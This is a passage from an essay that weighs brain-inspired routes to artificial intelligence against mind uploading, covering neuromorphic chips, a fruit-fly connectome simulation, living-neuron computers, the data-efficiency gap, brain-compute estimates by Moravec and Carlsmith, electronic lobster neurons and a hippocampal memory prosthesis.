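This training usually happens on GPUs, which gain little from the spikes because they process each zero like any other number. *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) compares a 194-million-parameter spiking language model with a GPT-2 model of about the same size. On a consumer GPU, the spiking model produced 23 tokens per second and GPT-2 produced 92. By a rough estimate, the spiking model used three times as much energy per token.

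Memory limits the size of the model a neuromorphic chip can hold. Each core of Loihi 2 has 128 kilobytes for synapses, or about 16 megabytes per chip. A model with 8 billion parameters needs 4 gigabytes even at four bits per parameter, so it would fill about 250 chips. Training it would take several times as many chips.

GPUs also have the advantage in software and money. A developer can write a conventional network in a widely used framework and run it on a GPU the same day, while Abreu and colleagues had to write low-level code for individual neurons. Nvidia sells enough GPUs to pay for a new generation every year or two. Loihi 2 and NorthPole are research chips, and few people outside their makers' partner laboratories have used either.

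Scholze and colleagues admit that demonstrations of their neuromorphic hardware lag behind mainstream AI, but they argue that AI is moving toward the kind of computation their hardware suits. Many language models now use only a few of their parts for each token, and they say GPUs are poorly suited to such irregular work. They are right about the trend, but companies already run these models on GPUs, and the active parts are big enough to keep the GPUs busy.

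The engineers can also say that spiking networks have never had chips made for training them. *SpikON* (2026) proposes such chips and puts their energy efficiency at 14 to 43 times that of a server GPU, depending on the comparison. However, it compares them on training spiking networks, which GPUs do badly. To displace the GPU, someone would have to show that a spiking network can match a conventional network's quality at a lower total cost, and nobody has done that for a large language model.

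The case for neuromorphic chips is stronger in hearing aids, drones and other devices that run on batteries and handle one input at a time. Those uses are good reasons to build the chips, but they have little to do with which kind of artificial mind comes first.

### A fly's connectome on twelve chips

Neuromorphic chips have a more direct link to emulation, because they handle irregular networks well when most neurons are inactive at any moment, and a simulated brain is such a network. Wang and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories ran a model of an adult fruit fly's brain on 12 Loihi 2 chips. The model has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. The researchers combined synapses that join the same two neurons, which reduced the total to 15 million connections.

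They stimulated about 20 neurons that respond to sugar and compared the resulting spikes with those in Brian 2, a simulator for ordinary computers. The firing rates mostly agreed, and the researchers traced the differences to simplifications they had made to fit the chip. They then made all the neurons fire at various background rates and measured how long one second of simulated activity took to run.

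| Average spikes per neuron per second | Brian 2 | Loihi 2 | Loihi 2's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (sugar experiment) | 4.4 seconds | 0.05 seconds | 82 times |
| 0.5 | 10.1 seconds | 0.19 seconds | 54 times |
| 5 | 10.7 seconds | 0.95 seconds | 11 times |
| 40 | 14.0 seconds | 5.8 seconds | 2.4 times |

The advantage depends heavily on neurons staying silent, as one would expect from the worked example. Wang and colleagues did not compare Loihi 2 with a GPU or report its energy use.

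The fly brain fit onto the chips only because the researchers compressed its connections in a way that would not work for a brain that learns. The most connected neuron receives input from 10,356 others, too many for one core's memory. The researchers rounded the weights to 512 possible values and let all of a neuron's inputs with the same weight share one entry, which reduced the largest number of entries for any neuron to 165. If the synapses changed with experience, inputs that shared an entry would soon need different weights, and the saving would disappear. Mind uploading could hardly leave out such changes, since without them the copied person would be unable to form new memories.

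Within about a year, *FPGAFly* (Ye, 2026) simulated a larger fly connectome without a neuromorphic chip. It used a single cheap FPGA, a general-purpose chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The simulation covered the brain and nerve cord of a male fly, with 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections. It took an average of 87 milliseconds to simulate 100 milliseconds of activity, but fell behind real time when very bright images made too many neurons fire.

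Ye's design handles spikes as events, so it uses the main idea of neuromorphic chips but not their hardware. It compresses the neurons' states to fit them in memory, and as a result only 42% of individual spikes matched those of the uncompressed version, though overall activity stayed very similar. Such a model fails the strict definition of emulation, and it could pass Sandberg and Bostrom's weaker test only if a real fly's brain is at least as noisy.

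The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, but earlier attempts to simulate it on Intel's first Loihi chip left some of them out, according to *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026).

Wang and colleagues estimate that a human brain has 10¹⁵ synapses. Simulating that many would take about 7,800 Hala Points, which would draw up to 20 megawatts, a million times the brain's own power. Better chips would lower these figures, but they would not help anyone scan a brain or measure how its synapses change, and emulating a brain requires both.

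### Living neurons on a chip

Cortical Labs, an Australian company, uses real neurons instead of imitating them. Its CL1 computer contains human neurons grown from stem cells on a chip covered in electrodes. Software sends signals to the cells as electrical pulses and reads their responses. The company says an earlier culture of neurons learned to play the video game Pong in 2021. In 2026, the company demonstrated the CL1 playing Doom.

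In August 2026 the National University of Singapore, Cortical Labs and the data-centre operator DayOne switched on a rack of 20 units. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) says that each unit holds about 800,000 neurons, while TechSpot's *That Doom-running, human brain cell-powered computer is headed for data centers* says 200,000. The cells last about six months before they need replacing. Nobody has published benchmarks that allow comparison with ordinary servers.

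The energy claims don't hold up well so far. *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* (Stan, 2026) reports the company's own figure of about 25 watts per unit. That is more than a human brain uses and far more than a handheld calculator uses, although the company's chief executive has said the CL1 uses less energy than a calculator. Even with 800,000 neurons, a unit uses about 31 microwatts per neuron, 14 times as much as Hala Point at full power. The neurons use very little of this, so most of it must go to the electronics and the equipment that keeps the cells alive.

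The CL1 resembles a brain more closely than any silicon chip does in what it is made of, but not in its wiring, because its neurons connect in the dish without the structure that a brain acquires as it develops. Its makers can also use neurons without knowing how they work, whereas mind uploading requires building that knowledge into a model. Even engineers who build with real neurons can therefore avoid much of the problem of uploading.

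## AI research that imitates how brains learn

Engineers can also copy how a brain learns without redesigning the chip. In 2012, the journal *Nature* asked four scientists whether the brain is a good model for machine intelligence, and two of them, Brooks and Hassabis, gave opposite answers.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought researchers were reasoning in a circle. Turing had based his theory of computation on a person doing sums with pencil and paper. Neuroscientists then spent 70 years describing the brain as a computer of Turing's kind, and AI researchers were using that description as a guide to building computers. Brooks doubted that the theory suited living things, whose actions keep changing what they sense next. He had no replacement but hoped somebody would find one.

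Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist at University College London and co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, complained that AI researchers mostly ignored the brain, and wanted them to copy its algorithms. He thought discoveries such as grid cells, which help animals navigate, might inspire new programs. And if neuroscientists found that the brain used an existing AI algorithm, that would suggest the algorithm belonged in a general intelligence.

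The Cambridge biologist Dennis Bray recommended copper and silicon for building ever more intelligent machines, but other materials for reproducing a human brain, because a synapse contains hundreds of different proteins and modellers were representing it with one line of code. Amnon Shashua, co-founder of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, argued that computers' fast signals and large memories suit them to different methods from the brain's, including brute-force search and learning from millions of examples. He still thought that knowing the brain's algorithms would help AI enormously.

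Bray's answer counts against premise 4, since he expected the two projects to need different designs. Shashua's answer best describes what happened later. He noted that the brain needs far less data than a computer, and that computers can work without being as data-efficient.

### What AI has borrowed

AI researchers have taken a fair number of ideas from neuroscience and simplified nearly all of them. The artificial neuron dates from 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts observed that a neuron either fires or does not, and proposed that networks of such units could do logic. A unit with two inputs and a threshold of two fires only if both inputs are on, so it computes "and". With a threshold of one, it computes "or".

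Modern neural networks have mostly dropped all-or-none firing, and they represent each synapse with a single weight. Stanford HAI's *The intertwined quest for understanding biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence* (2018) contrasts this with the hippocampus, a brain region needed for recent memories, where each synapse contains a network of chemical reactions among hundreds of kinds of molecules.

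Convolutional networks take their layout from the visual cortex, where neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring patches of the visual field. A convolutional network slides one small grid of weights across an image and records how well each patch matches the grid. A 5 × 5 grid has 24 × 24 = 576 possible positions on an image of 28 × 28 pixels. The network uses the same 25 weights at every position, whereas separate weights for each position would require 14,400. Engineers added this sharing as a shortcut that suits computers, but the brain has no known way of doing it, since each neuron has its own synapses.

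In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards, and here the borrowing went both ways. Experiments on how animals learn to expect food inspired an algorithm called temporal-difference learning, which calculates a prediction error:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V is the reward the program predicts from a situation onwards, r is the reward it has just received, and γ is a number up to 1 that discounts later rewards. The program then adjusts V(now) by a fraction of δ.

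Suppose a monkey hears a tone and then gets juice worth 1, with γ set to 1. At first it expects nothing, so the error at the juice is 1. After training, V is 1 once the tone has sounded, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and the positive error now occurs at the tone. If the juice never comes, the error is −1. Neuroscientists found the same pattern in neurons that release dopamine. These neurons fire at unexpected juice, but after training they fire at the tone instead, and they stop firing when expected juice doesn't arrive. The algorithm gave neuroscientists an explanation of what these neurons do, although writing it required no knowledge of dopamine.

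Backpropagation, the standard training method, adjusts each weight according to its effect on the error. It has no clear counterpart in the brain, where a synapse seems to adjust using only local information, such as the activity of the two neurons it joins and chemical signals about reward. Researchers have devised learning rules that also use only local information, but according to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), none matches backpropagation on the largest AI workloads. This is unsurprising, because such rules suit slow, noisy hardware with little long-distance communication, and GPUs do not have those limitations.

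### The data gap

The advantage that people now cite most often is the brain's ability to learn from little data. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, write that children can acquire language from fewer than 100 million words. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* gives about the same figure for a 12-year-old and "tens of trillions" of tokens for a leading language model. If we take 20 trillion tokens, at two per word:

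20 trillion tokens ÷ 2 = 10 trillion words

10 trillion words ÷ 100 million words = 100,000

The essay's estimate of the gap, "roughly four orders of magnitude" (a factor of 10,000), is lower than its own figures imply. English text usually needs fewer than two tokens per word, so the true ratio is probably somewhat above 100,000.

Some of that data goes into teaching a language model more than any 12-year-old knows, including dozens of languages, several programming languages and a good deal of law. But breadth can't be the whole explanation, because Warstadt and colleagues found that models still did worse than people on many tests. The gap also appears in narrower skills. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, played 4.9 million games against itself before it beat human masters. A person would have to play about 450 games a day for 30 years to match that.

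One objection is that a child hears words while also seeing, touching and doing things, and if we counted all of this as tokens, the child's data might equal or exceed a language model's. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, replied in a comment on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* that over 99% of sensory data is probably visual, yet people blind from birth are about as intelligent as anyone else. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* makes a similar reply, though it concedes that deaf and blind people do much worse on language tasks.

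I think this rules out the amount of visual data as the explanation for the gap. It is weaker evidence against action as the explanation, since a blind child still handles objects, asks questions and chooses what to explore. In theory, choosing data well could explain the entire gap. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* doubts that it does, because what children choose to explore doesn't look especially informative.

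Evolution also gives a child a head start, but the genome limits how detailed it can be. The genome's three billion base pairs hold two bits each, or 750 megabytes in total, and only part of that concerns the brain. Even the whole genome would supply only one bit for every 25,000 of the brain's estimated 150 trillion synapses. It can therefore specify a general layout, learning rules and drives such as hunger and curiosity, but not the strength of each connection.

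Prior knowledge, whether inherited or learned, matters a lot. In a 2018 experiment, Dubey and colleagues altered a simple video game so that ladders, enemies and keys no longer looked like what they were. People took less than two minutes to finish the original game and more than 20 to finish the altered one. Most of the changes had little effect on a learning program tested on a smaller version, because it had no prior knowledge of objects such as ladders.

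The brain's size may help too, since larger networks need less data. A standard formula for a language model's error is

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data and the other letters are constants. When developers divide their computing power efficiently between N and D, the last two terms are about equal. An infinitely large network would eliminate the middle term, so D could shrink until the last term doubled. With β at about 0.37, D would shrink by a factor of 2^(1/0.37), or roughly 7. *Scaling hypothesis 2 are humans just more over parameterized* likewise puts the maximum saving at about one order of magnitude. That leaves most of a 100,000-fold gap unexplained, assuming the formula holds so far beyond the networks that researchers fitted it to.

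Byrnes proposes a fairer test than counting words, in which a general learning program gets the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, then 30 hours of driving lessons. He says no existing algorithm would then be able to drive like a person. The essay's author agrees that some ideas are missing, but sees a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing program would learn to drive as well as a human from about two years of varied driving. Nobody has run either experiment. The result would matter for premise 3, because if experience, inheritance and size explain most of the gap, engineers may need to copy little of the brain's learning algorithm.

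### Spaun

Spaun, which Chris Eliasmith and his colleagues at the University of Waterloo published in 2012, is the best-known attempt to give a single brain-like model many abilities. It has 2.5 million simulated spiking neurons, about one for every 34,000 in a human brain. They form groups that correspond to brain areas such as the visual cortex, the prefrontal cortex and the basal ganglia, which help select actions. Spaun receives images of 28 × 28 pixels and answers by drawing with a simulated arm.

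The model performs eight tasks, including copying handwritten digits, recognising them, counting, remembering lists, learning which of several choices brings the most reward, and completing patterns like those in intelligence tests. It switches between tasks when instructed, without any changes to the network. It recognised about 94% of handwritten digits, and it remembered the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, as people do.

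Spaun took hours of computing to simulate one second. More seriously, it hardly learns. Eliasmith's team decided what each group of neurons should compute, then solved for the connection weights that would make it do so. Apart from some learning from rewards, Spaun's abilities were built in, and it cannot learn a ninth task by practice. An ordinary convolutional network recognises the same kind of digits with over 99% accuracy.

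The model shows that spiking neurons in a roughly brain-like arrangement can produce quite varied behaviour, including some human-like mistakes. But its weights came from mathematics rather than a connectome, so building it took much less data than building an emulation would.

Eliasmith (2015), in *On the Eve of Artificial Minds*, called brain-based methods the "difference that makes a difference" between newer work and traditional AI. He was not convinced by the rival view that ordinary backpropagation would be enough in sufficiently large networks. That approach has since done much better than he expected.

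### How much brain knowledge would be needed?

Byrnes makes the best case I know for accepting premise 3 while rejecting premise 4. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, he argues that if a brain circuit does something useful, people can work out what it does and why that helps, then write ordinary code that does the same, without discovering how the neurons do it.

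Byrnes's main example is a cluster of about 30 neurons that controls rhythmic movements in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. Neuroscientists have its connectome and have studied it for decades, yet they still cannot fully explain how it works, while he could write a one-line program that produces the rhythm.

He suspects that many circuits are like this because evolution uses whatever works. In 1996 Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to design a circuit from 37 logic gates on a reconfigurable chip. The circuit worked, but it relied on electrical quirks of that chip and behaved differently on supposedly identical ones.

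Byrnes is most confident about the neocortex, the large outer part of the brain, which he regards as a fairly uniform machine for learning patterns and choosing actions. He is much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, where an instinct might help in 500 situations, hurt in 499, and have no tidy reason for existing. He calls his optimism about building AGI this way within a few decades a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling". He still favours the approach, and the Future of Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it’s Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* (2025) introduces him as discussing why it might be the most plausible route to AGI.

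The stomach example is an easier case than the neocortex because anyone can see that the output is a rhythm. Nobody can yet describe what the neocortex computes precisely enough to program it, and finding that description might take a lot of neuroscience. Still, Byrnes is surely right that it would take less neuroscience than an emulation would. Asked about mind uploading, he said he expected AGI to come first. He doubted that even a scan of every neuron and synapse would produce a copy that felt and acted like the original person.

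### Comparisons with ordinary methods

So far, methods derived from the brain have not beaten ordinary machine learning overall. The BabyLM contests, which began in 2023, provide some of the clearest comparisons because all entrants in a track have the same limit on training words, 100 million in one track and 10 million in another. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports the entries' scores on language tasks and on human-likeness, which includes how well a model predicts people's reading times and the order in which children learn words.

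| Track and model | Language tasks | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|
| **100 million words** | | |
| GPT-2, ordinary training | 55.4 | 17.1 |
| GPT-BERT, based on the 2024 winner | 62.7 | 24.2 |
| Simple-Diffusion, 2025 winner on language | 58.4 | 12.6 |
| CLASS-IT, 2025 winner on human-likeness | 52.9 | 20.4 |
| **10 million words** | | |
| GPT-2, ordinary training | 49.1 | 19.8 |
| GPT-BERT, based on the 2024 winner | 57.3 | 13.4 |
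| AMLM-Hard-Decay, 2025 winner on language | 58.3 | 8.4 |
| MoEP, 2025 winner on human-likeness | 53.2 | 31.5 |

In the larger track, neither new winner beat GPT-BERT on either measure. GPT-BERT's advantage comes from its design and from learning both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden ones, a machine-learning technique that children are not known to use.

The most popular approach in 2025 was curriculum learning, in which a model starts with easy material and then moves to harder material, much as a child does. It again did worse than changing the network or its training goal. In another track, models learned from a teacher's feedback. The winner scored 54.4 on language tasks, slightly below the GPT-2 model trained on 100 million words without a teacher, even though the winner's teacher was a language model trained on far more text.

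These contests show that a network can learn a surprising amount of grammar from about as many words as a child hears. Some small models matched one with 70 billion parameters on a grammar test. But Wilcox et al. (2025) concluded from the first contest that the successful methods were not yet cognitively plausible. The small models also fell well short of children at understanding what a speaker implies, and they could not reliably learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt. *BabyLM Turns 4* (Choshen, Cotterell et al., 2026) announced a fourth contest with a new multilingual track.

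Programs that plan with a model of the world offer better evidence for borrowing from brains. Edward Tolman's experiments showed that rats navigate using mental maps, and some AI researchers have pursued the same general idea. Dreamer 4 (2025) learned to simulate the video game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, then practised inside that simulation. It was the first program to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without playing the actual game during training, and it outperformed earlier programs that had used 100 times as much data. EfficientZero V2 (2024) exceeded typical human scores on a set of Atari games after about two hours of play on each, though it did badly on some games with rare rewards.

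These programs copy the brain only very loosely. They use backpropagation, and they save data by doing more computing for each experience. Researchers have also saved data without imitating biology. In 2026 Lee and colleagues first trained a language model on patterns generated by simple grid-based rules, and it then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. That gain is useful but tiny compared with a 100,000-fold gap.

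Continual learning, the ability to keep learning without losing old skills, is another area where brains do better. When a network learns a second task, the new training can overwrite the weights that it needed for the first. One remedy borrows from the way synapses seem to stabilise after learning. It adds a penalty to the error on the new task:

total error = new error + λ Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of a weight after the first task, Fᵢ estimates how important that weight was, and λ sets the strength of the protection. Important weights become harder to change, while the others can still change freely. This reduces forgetting, but too much protection makes it hard to learn anything new. As of June 2026, *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* still described continual learning outside easily simulated tasks as unsolved.

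### Companies betting on data efficiency

Investors have put a lot of money into closing the data gap. Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco laboratory founded in late 2025, estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. The calculation above supports the lower figure, while the higher one would fit a young child who had heard about 10 million words.

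Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million in January 2026. In October, although it had no product on sale, it raised another $1 billion at a valuation of $6 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). Core Automation, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, wants models that need 100 times less data and learn continually. Flourish, run by Thomas Reardon, was reportedly seeking about $500 million for brain-inspired AI that uses less energy.

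The valuations show that investors take the problem seriously, but they are not evidence that copying the brain will solve it. Blasting News' *Flapping Airplanes* (2026) describes the company's founders as taking inspiration from the brain without committing to imitating neurons. Some of the company's work is unrelated to biology, such as rewriting the software that runs Nvidia's chips to get more computing out of each one.

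## Reproducing a function without copying the mechanism

The name Flapping Airplanes alludes to an old comparison between building minds and building aircraft. Aeroplanes fly without feathers or flapping, so perhaps a machine can think without anything like neurons. Philosophers use the term multiple realizability for the idea that quite different mechanisms can perform the same function. A clock, for example, can keep time with a pendulum or a quartz crystal.

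Engineers can reproduce a clock's function without copying its mechanism. This counts against premise 3 only if the same is true of general intelligence and engineers can find another mechanism sooner than they could copy the brain's.

### Bats, buzzards and the Wright brothers

In the 1890s the French engineer Clément Ader built steam-powered flying machines with wings like a bat's. Historians usually accept that he made a hop of about 50 metres in 1890. Robitzski (2017), in *Artificial intelligence pioneers need to stop obsessing over themselves*, is too generous in crediting him with several hundred metres. The French army gave up on a later machine after trials in 1897. Ader had no good way to control either machine.

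The Wright brothers, who made the first controlled, powered flights in 1903, studied birds too. Wilbur noticed that buzzards regain their balance in a gust by twisting the tips of their wings. The brothers ran cables to the wingtips of their aircraft so the pilot could twist one side up and the other down, which changed the lift on each side and rolled the aircraft level.

They took little else from birds. A bird's wings both hold it up and drive it forward, while the Wrights used fixed wings for lift and propellers for thrust. To work out how large the wings should be, they used an equation that was already decades old:

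L = k × A × V² × C

L is the lift in pounds, A is the wing's area in square feet, V is the airspeed in miles per hour, and C depends on the wing's shape and angle. The usual value for the constant k was 0.005, but the Wrights' gliders produced much less lift than it predicted, and they settled on about 0.0033. They also built a wind tunnel and measured C for well over 100 small wings. At 30 miles per hour, with 510 square feet of wing and C at 0.5, the corrected equation gives

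0.0033 × 510 × 30² × 0.5 ≈ 757 pounds,

which is about what their 1903 aircraft weighed with a pilot. The old constant would have promised nearly 1,150 pounds.

Robitzski was reporting on a public discussion of AI and brought up Ader to support one speaker, the physicist Max Tegmark, who called the focus on brains "carbon chauvinism". Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, told the same audience that engineers should take inspiration from biology without simply copying it, because retracing evolution would be very difficult. LeCun has also used Ader's machine as an example in lectures, where he asks what the equivalent of aerodynamics is for intelligence.

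The comparison between flight and intelligence is weakest on the question of which features to copy. The Wrights could measure lift in pounds and work on lift, thrust and control separately. General intelligence has no agreed theory, so nobody can say for certain which features of the brain matter and which are unnecessary, as a bird's feathers are for a flying machine. An engineer might therefore reasonably copy more of the brain than necessary.

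But a theory may matter less than this suggests. Mathematicians were still working out why a wing produces lift when the Wrights first flew, so the brothers could not have explained it properly. They relied on measurements to judge whether a change had helped. AI researchers have such measurements for many tasks, which is how language models came to write well without anyone having a theory of writing. The main difficulty is measuring general ability, which, unlike lift, isn't one quantity and includes performance on tasks that nobody has thought of testing.

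Aircraft engineers reproduced only the parts of bird flight that people would pay for. An airliner is faster than any bird and carries far more, but it can't land on a branch or live on seeds. The first artificial minds could likewise surpass brains at some tasks and be unable to do others.

### What a retina does

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, applied similar reasoning to the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, chose it because it was the best understood major part of the human nervous system. It processes an image in four stages:

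1. About 100 million photocells detect light.
2. Horizontal cells average the signals over large patches of the image, and bipolar cells average them over smaller ones.
3. Amacrine cells combine these averages with their own short-term memory to detect spots, lines and motion.
4. A million ganglion cells send the results down the optic nerve, each about ten times a second.

A program can do a simple version of this by taking the average brightness of a small square of the image and subtracting the average of a larger square around it. On a blank wall of brightness 50, the result is 50 − 50 = 0. Near the boundary between a bright area at 90 and a dark one at 10, the small square might lie entirely in the bright area while a third of the large square lies in the dark one. The averages are then 90 and about 63, and the difference of about 27 indicates an edge. With squares of 3 × 3 and 9 × 9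 pixels, the calculation takes 88 additions, two divisions and a subtraction.

Moravec estimated that good computer-vision programs needed at least 100 instructions for each such result. Matching the whole retina would therefore take

1,000,000 results × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second.

With 100 million neurons in the retina, that is only 10 instructions per neuron per second, so the program clearly isn't simulating neurons. Simulating them would take vastly more computation. The online discussion *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* quotes a 1985 article in the magazine *Byte* claiming that a Cray supercomputer would need at least several minutes to simulate 10 milliseconds of one retinal nerve cell's activity. At three minutes, the simulation runs 18,000 times slower than the cell. Moravec thought that a Cray 2, a newer model, was about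 powerful enough to do the entire retina's work in real time. Both figures are rough, but even large errors would leave an enormous gap between the computation needed to do the retina's job and the computation needed to simulate its cells.

### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times its volume, because retinal neurons are unusually small. He chose a factor of 10,000 as a compromise, which gave 10 trillion instructions per second. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998), he scaled by volume alone, which raised the estimate to 100 trillion. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), he recalled that the original estimate had used the number of neurons, but scaling by neuron count would have given only 1 trillion.

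So the choice of scaling factor alone can change the answer a hundredfold. The method also assumes that the rest of the brain does the same kind of work as the retina, and that equally efficient programs exist for it. In 1998, programmers had such programs for detecting edges and motion, but nobody had one for holding a conversation.

Moravec's figure of 100 trillion instructions per second, spread over 100 billion neurons, comes to 1,000 per neuron, which he acknowledged was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He had in mind programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

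Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made a more careful attempt in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods.

- The mechanistic method asks how much computing it takes to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to perform its tasks. If 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses each second, and each one needs between 1 and 100 operations, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second).
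- The functional method is Moravec's. It starts from a part of the brain whose work computers can already do and scales up.
- The limit method uses physics. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain's 20 watts could pay for at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't be doing more operations than that.
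- The communication method reasons from how much information the brain moves around. Carlsmith discusses it only briefly.

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10²¹. He gave the retina comparison less weight than the mechanistic method because the rest of the brain may work differently and nobody knows how much computing it takes to reproduce everything the retina does. Some recent network models of retinal neurons suggest higher figures than Moravec's, though Carlsmith considers them weak evidence.

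He also warns that none of these methods finds the minimum computation needed, because the most efficient way to do a task may not resemble the brain's. This is a quantitative version of the reply to premise 3. His estimate is for matching what a brain can do, and a detailed emulation of a particular brain could require far more computation.

The history of these forecasts suggests that machines lacked more than computing power. In the 1980s Moravec predicted that a $10,000 computer would reach 10 trillion operations per second by 2020 or 2030. In 2020 Carlsmith listed a chip that cost about that much and was ten times faster, yet no machine had general human-level ability. He stresses that the right software might be very hard to create, and his estimate leaves open whether engineers would get it from neuroscience or elsewhere.

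### An electronic neuron in a lobster

Nobody tested Moravec's program by connecting it to an optic nerve. A team at the University of California, San Diego, did carry out a test of that kind on a much simpler circuit, 14 neurons that control how food passes through a spiny lobster's stomach. (Byrnes's example of a rhythm that is easier to program than to explain comes from the same cluster of cells.)

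Researchers removed crucial neurons from the circuit, which disrupted its rhythm, and then restored the normal rhythm by wiring in an electronic neuron made from $7.50 worth of parts (UCSD, 1999). A detailed biological model of one of these cells involves hundreds of variables, but the researchers needed only three.

Several years before the San Diego neuron, Renaud-LeMasson, Marder and colleagues had connected computer-model neurons to a living circuit in *Hybrid Circuits of Interacting Computer Model and Biological Neurons*. The university was therefore wrong to call the San Diego work the first time that artificial and biological neurons had worked together in a network. The San Diego neuron was still a notable advance, because a cheap analogue circuit could work with living neurons without a computer.

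Pinto, Varona and colleagues, in *Synchronous Behavior of Two Coupled Electronic Neurons*, give the equations for a version with a fourth variable:

dx/dt = ay + bx² − cx³ − dz + I

dy/dt = e − fx² − y − gw

dz/dt = μ(−z + S(x + h))

dw/dt = ν(−kw + r(y + l))

Here x is the neuron's voltage, y is a fast current, I is an external current, and the other letters apart from z and w are constants. The variable z changes slowly because μ is only about 0.002. While the neuron is firing, x is high and z gradually rises. Since the first equation subtracts z, the voltage eventually falls and the burst of spikes ends. Then z declines until another burst can start. The variable w, which represents calcium moving in and out of stores inside the cell, changes even more slowly and makes some bursts longer than others.

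The circuit contains no calcium, membrane or channels, so it reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour by different means. But the team fitted the model to recordings of isolated lobster neurons rather than deriving its behaviour from general principles, and in experiments with living cells they adjusted the shape of the circuit's output to resemble each cell's.

The match was also only approximate. Both the living and the electronic neurons behave chaotically, so nobody could expect them to agree spike for spike. Pinto and colleagues instead compared how pairs of electronic neurons and pairs of living ones synchronize as the connection within each pair gets stronger. They found "excellent qualitative agreement", but had not checked the finer details in living cells.

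The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects people to upload their minds, said at an *Information Technology Symposium* (2000) that these experiments were not definitive but suggested that the models were "pretty close".

The San Diego team planned to replace all of the circuit's neurons, one after another. *A network of electronic neural oscillators* later reported that three linked electronic neurons burst together much as the lobster's pacemaker cells do. The experiment compared the electronic circuit with a separate living one and did not replace the whole living circuit.

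### A memory implant

Memory is a much harder test. Theodore Berger of the University of Southern California and his colleagues set out to build a device that could take over when signals no longer pass from one region of the hippocampus, CA3, to another, CA1. *A cortical neural prosthesis for restoring and enhancing memory* (Berger, Hampson and colleagues, 2011) states that the surrounding healthy circuitry must be able to recognise the artificial connections.

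The device records spikes in CA3, predicts which spikes CA1 should produce, and delivers them to CA1 as electrical pulses. For each output neuron, the model adds up three things:

potential = effect of recent input spikes + after-effect of the neuron's own spikes + noise

The model predicts a spike when the potential crosses a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1, and two input spikes contribute 0.7 and 0.5. Ignoring noise, the potential reaches 1.2 and the neuron fires. If that spike's after-effect is −0.6, the same two inputs a moment later bring the potential only to 0.6, and the neuron does not fire.

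The researchers set the sizes of these effects by fitting the model to recordings, without measuring any synapses. The model therefore has the general form of a neuron but leaves out the chemistry that makes a real one behave that way.

The first tests were on rats that had to remember which of two levers they had pressed and then choose the other. *Memory Prosthesis* reports that rats with a damaged connection between CA3 and CA1 chose correctly less than 50% of the time, no better than guessing, but more than 90% of the time with the device.

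Human tests followed in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus for medical reasons. *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Hampson, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes stimulation based on each patient's own firing patterns. Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) reports that memory improved by 35 to 37% over the patients' baseline. Live Science's *Military-Funded Study Successfully Tests 'Prosthetic Memory' Brain Implants* gives the number of participants as 15, while *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* (Mo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives it as 8. The larger number may include patients who took part but did not receive this kind of stimulation.

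A later version was less successful. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) tested fixed patterns of pulses in 14 patients. They calculated one pattern per patient for each of five picture categories, such as animals or tools, and delivered it while the patient looked at a picture from that category. Memory changed significantly in 22.4% of the combinations of patient and category, with nearly two improvements for every decline. Among patients with impaired memory and electrodes on both sides of the brain, the figure was 37.9%, with more than four improvements for every decline. The researchers say their patterns were not yet accurate enough to improve memory consistently.

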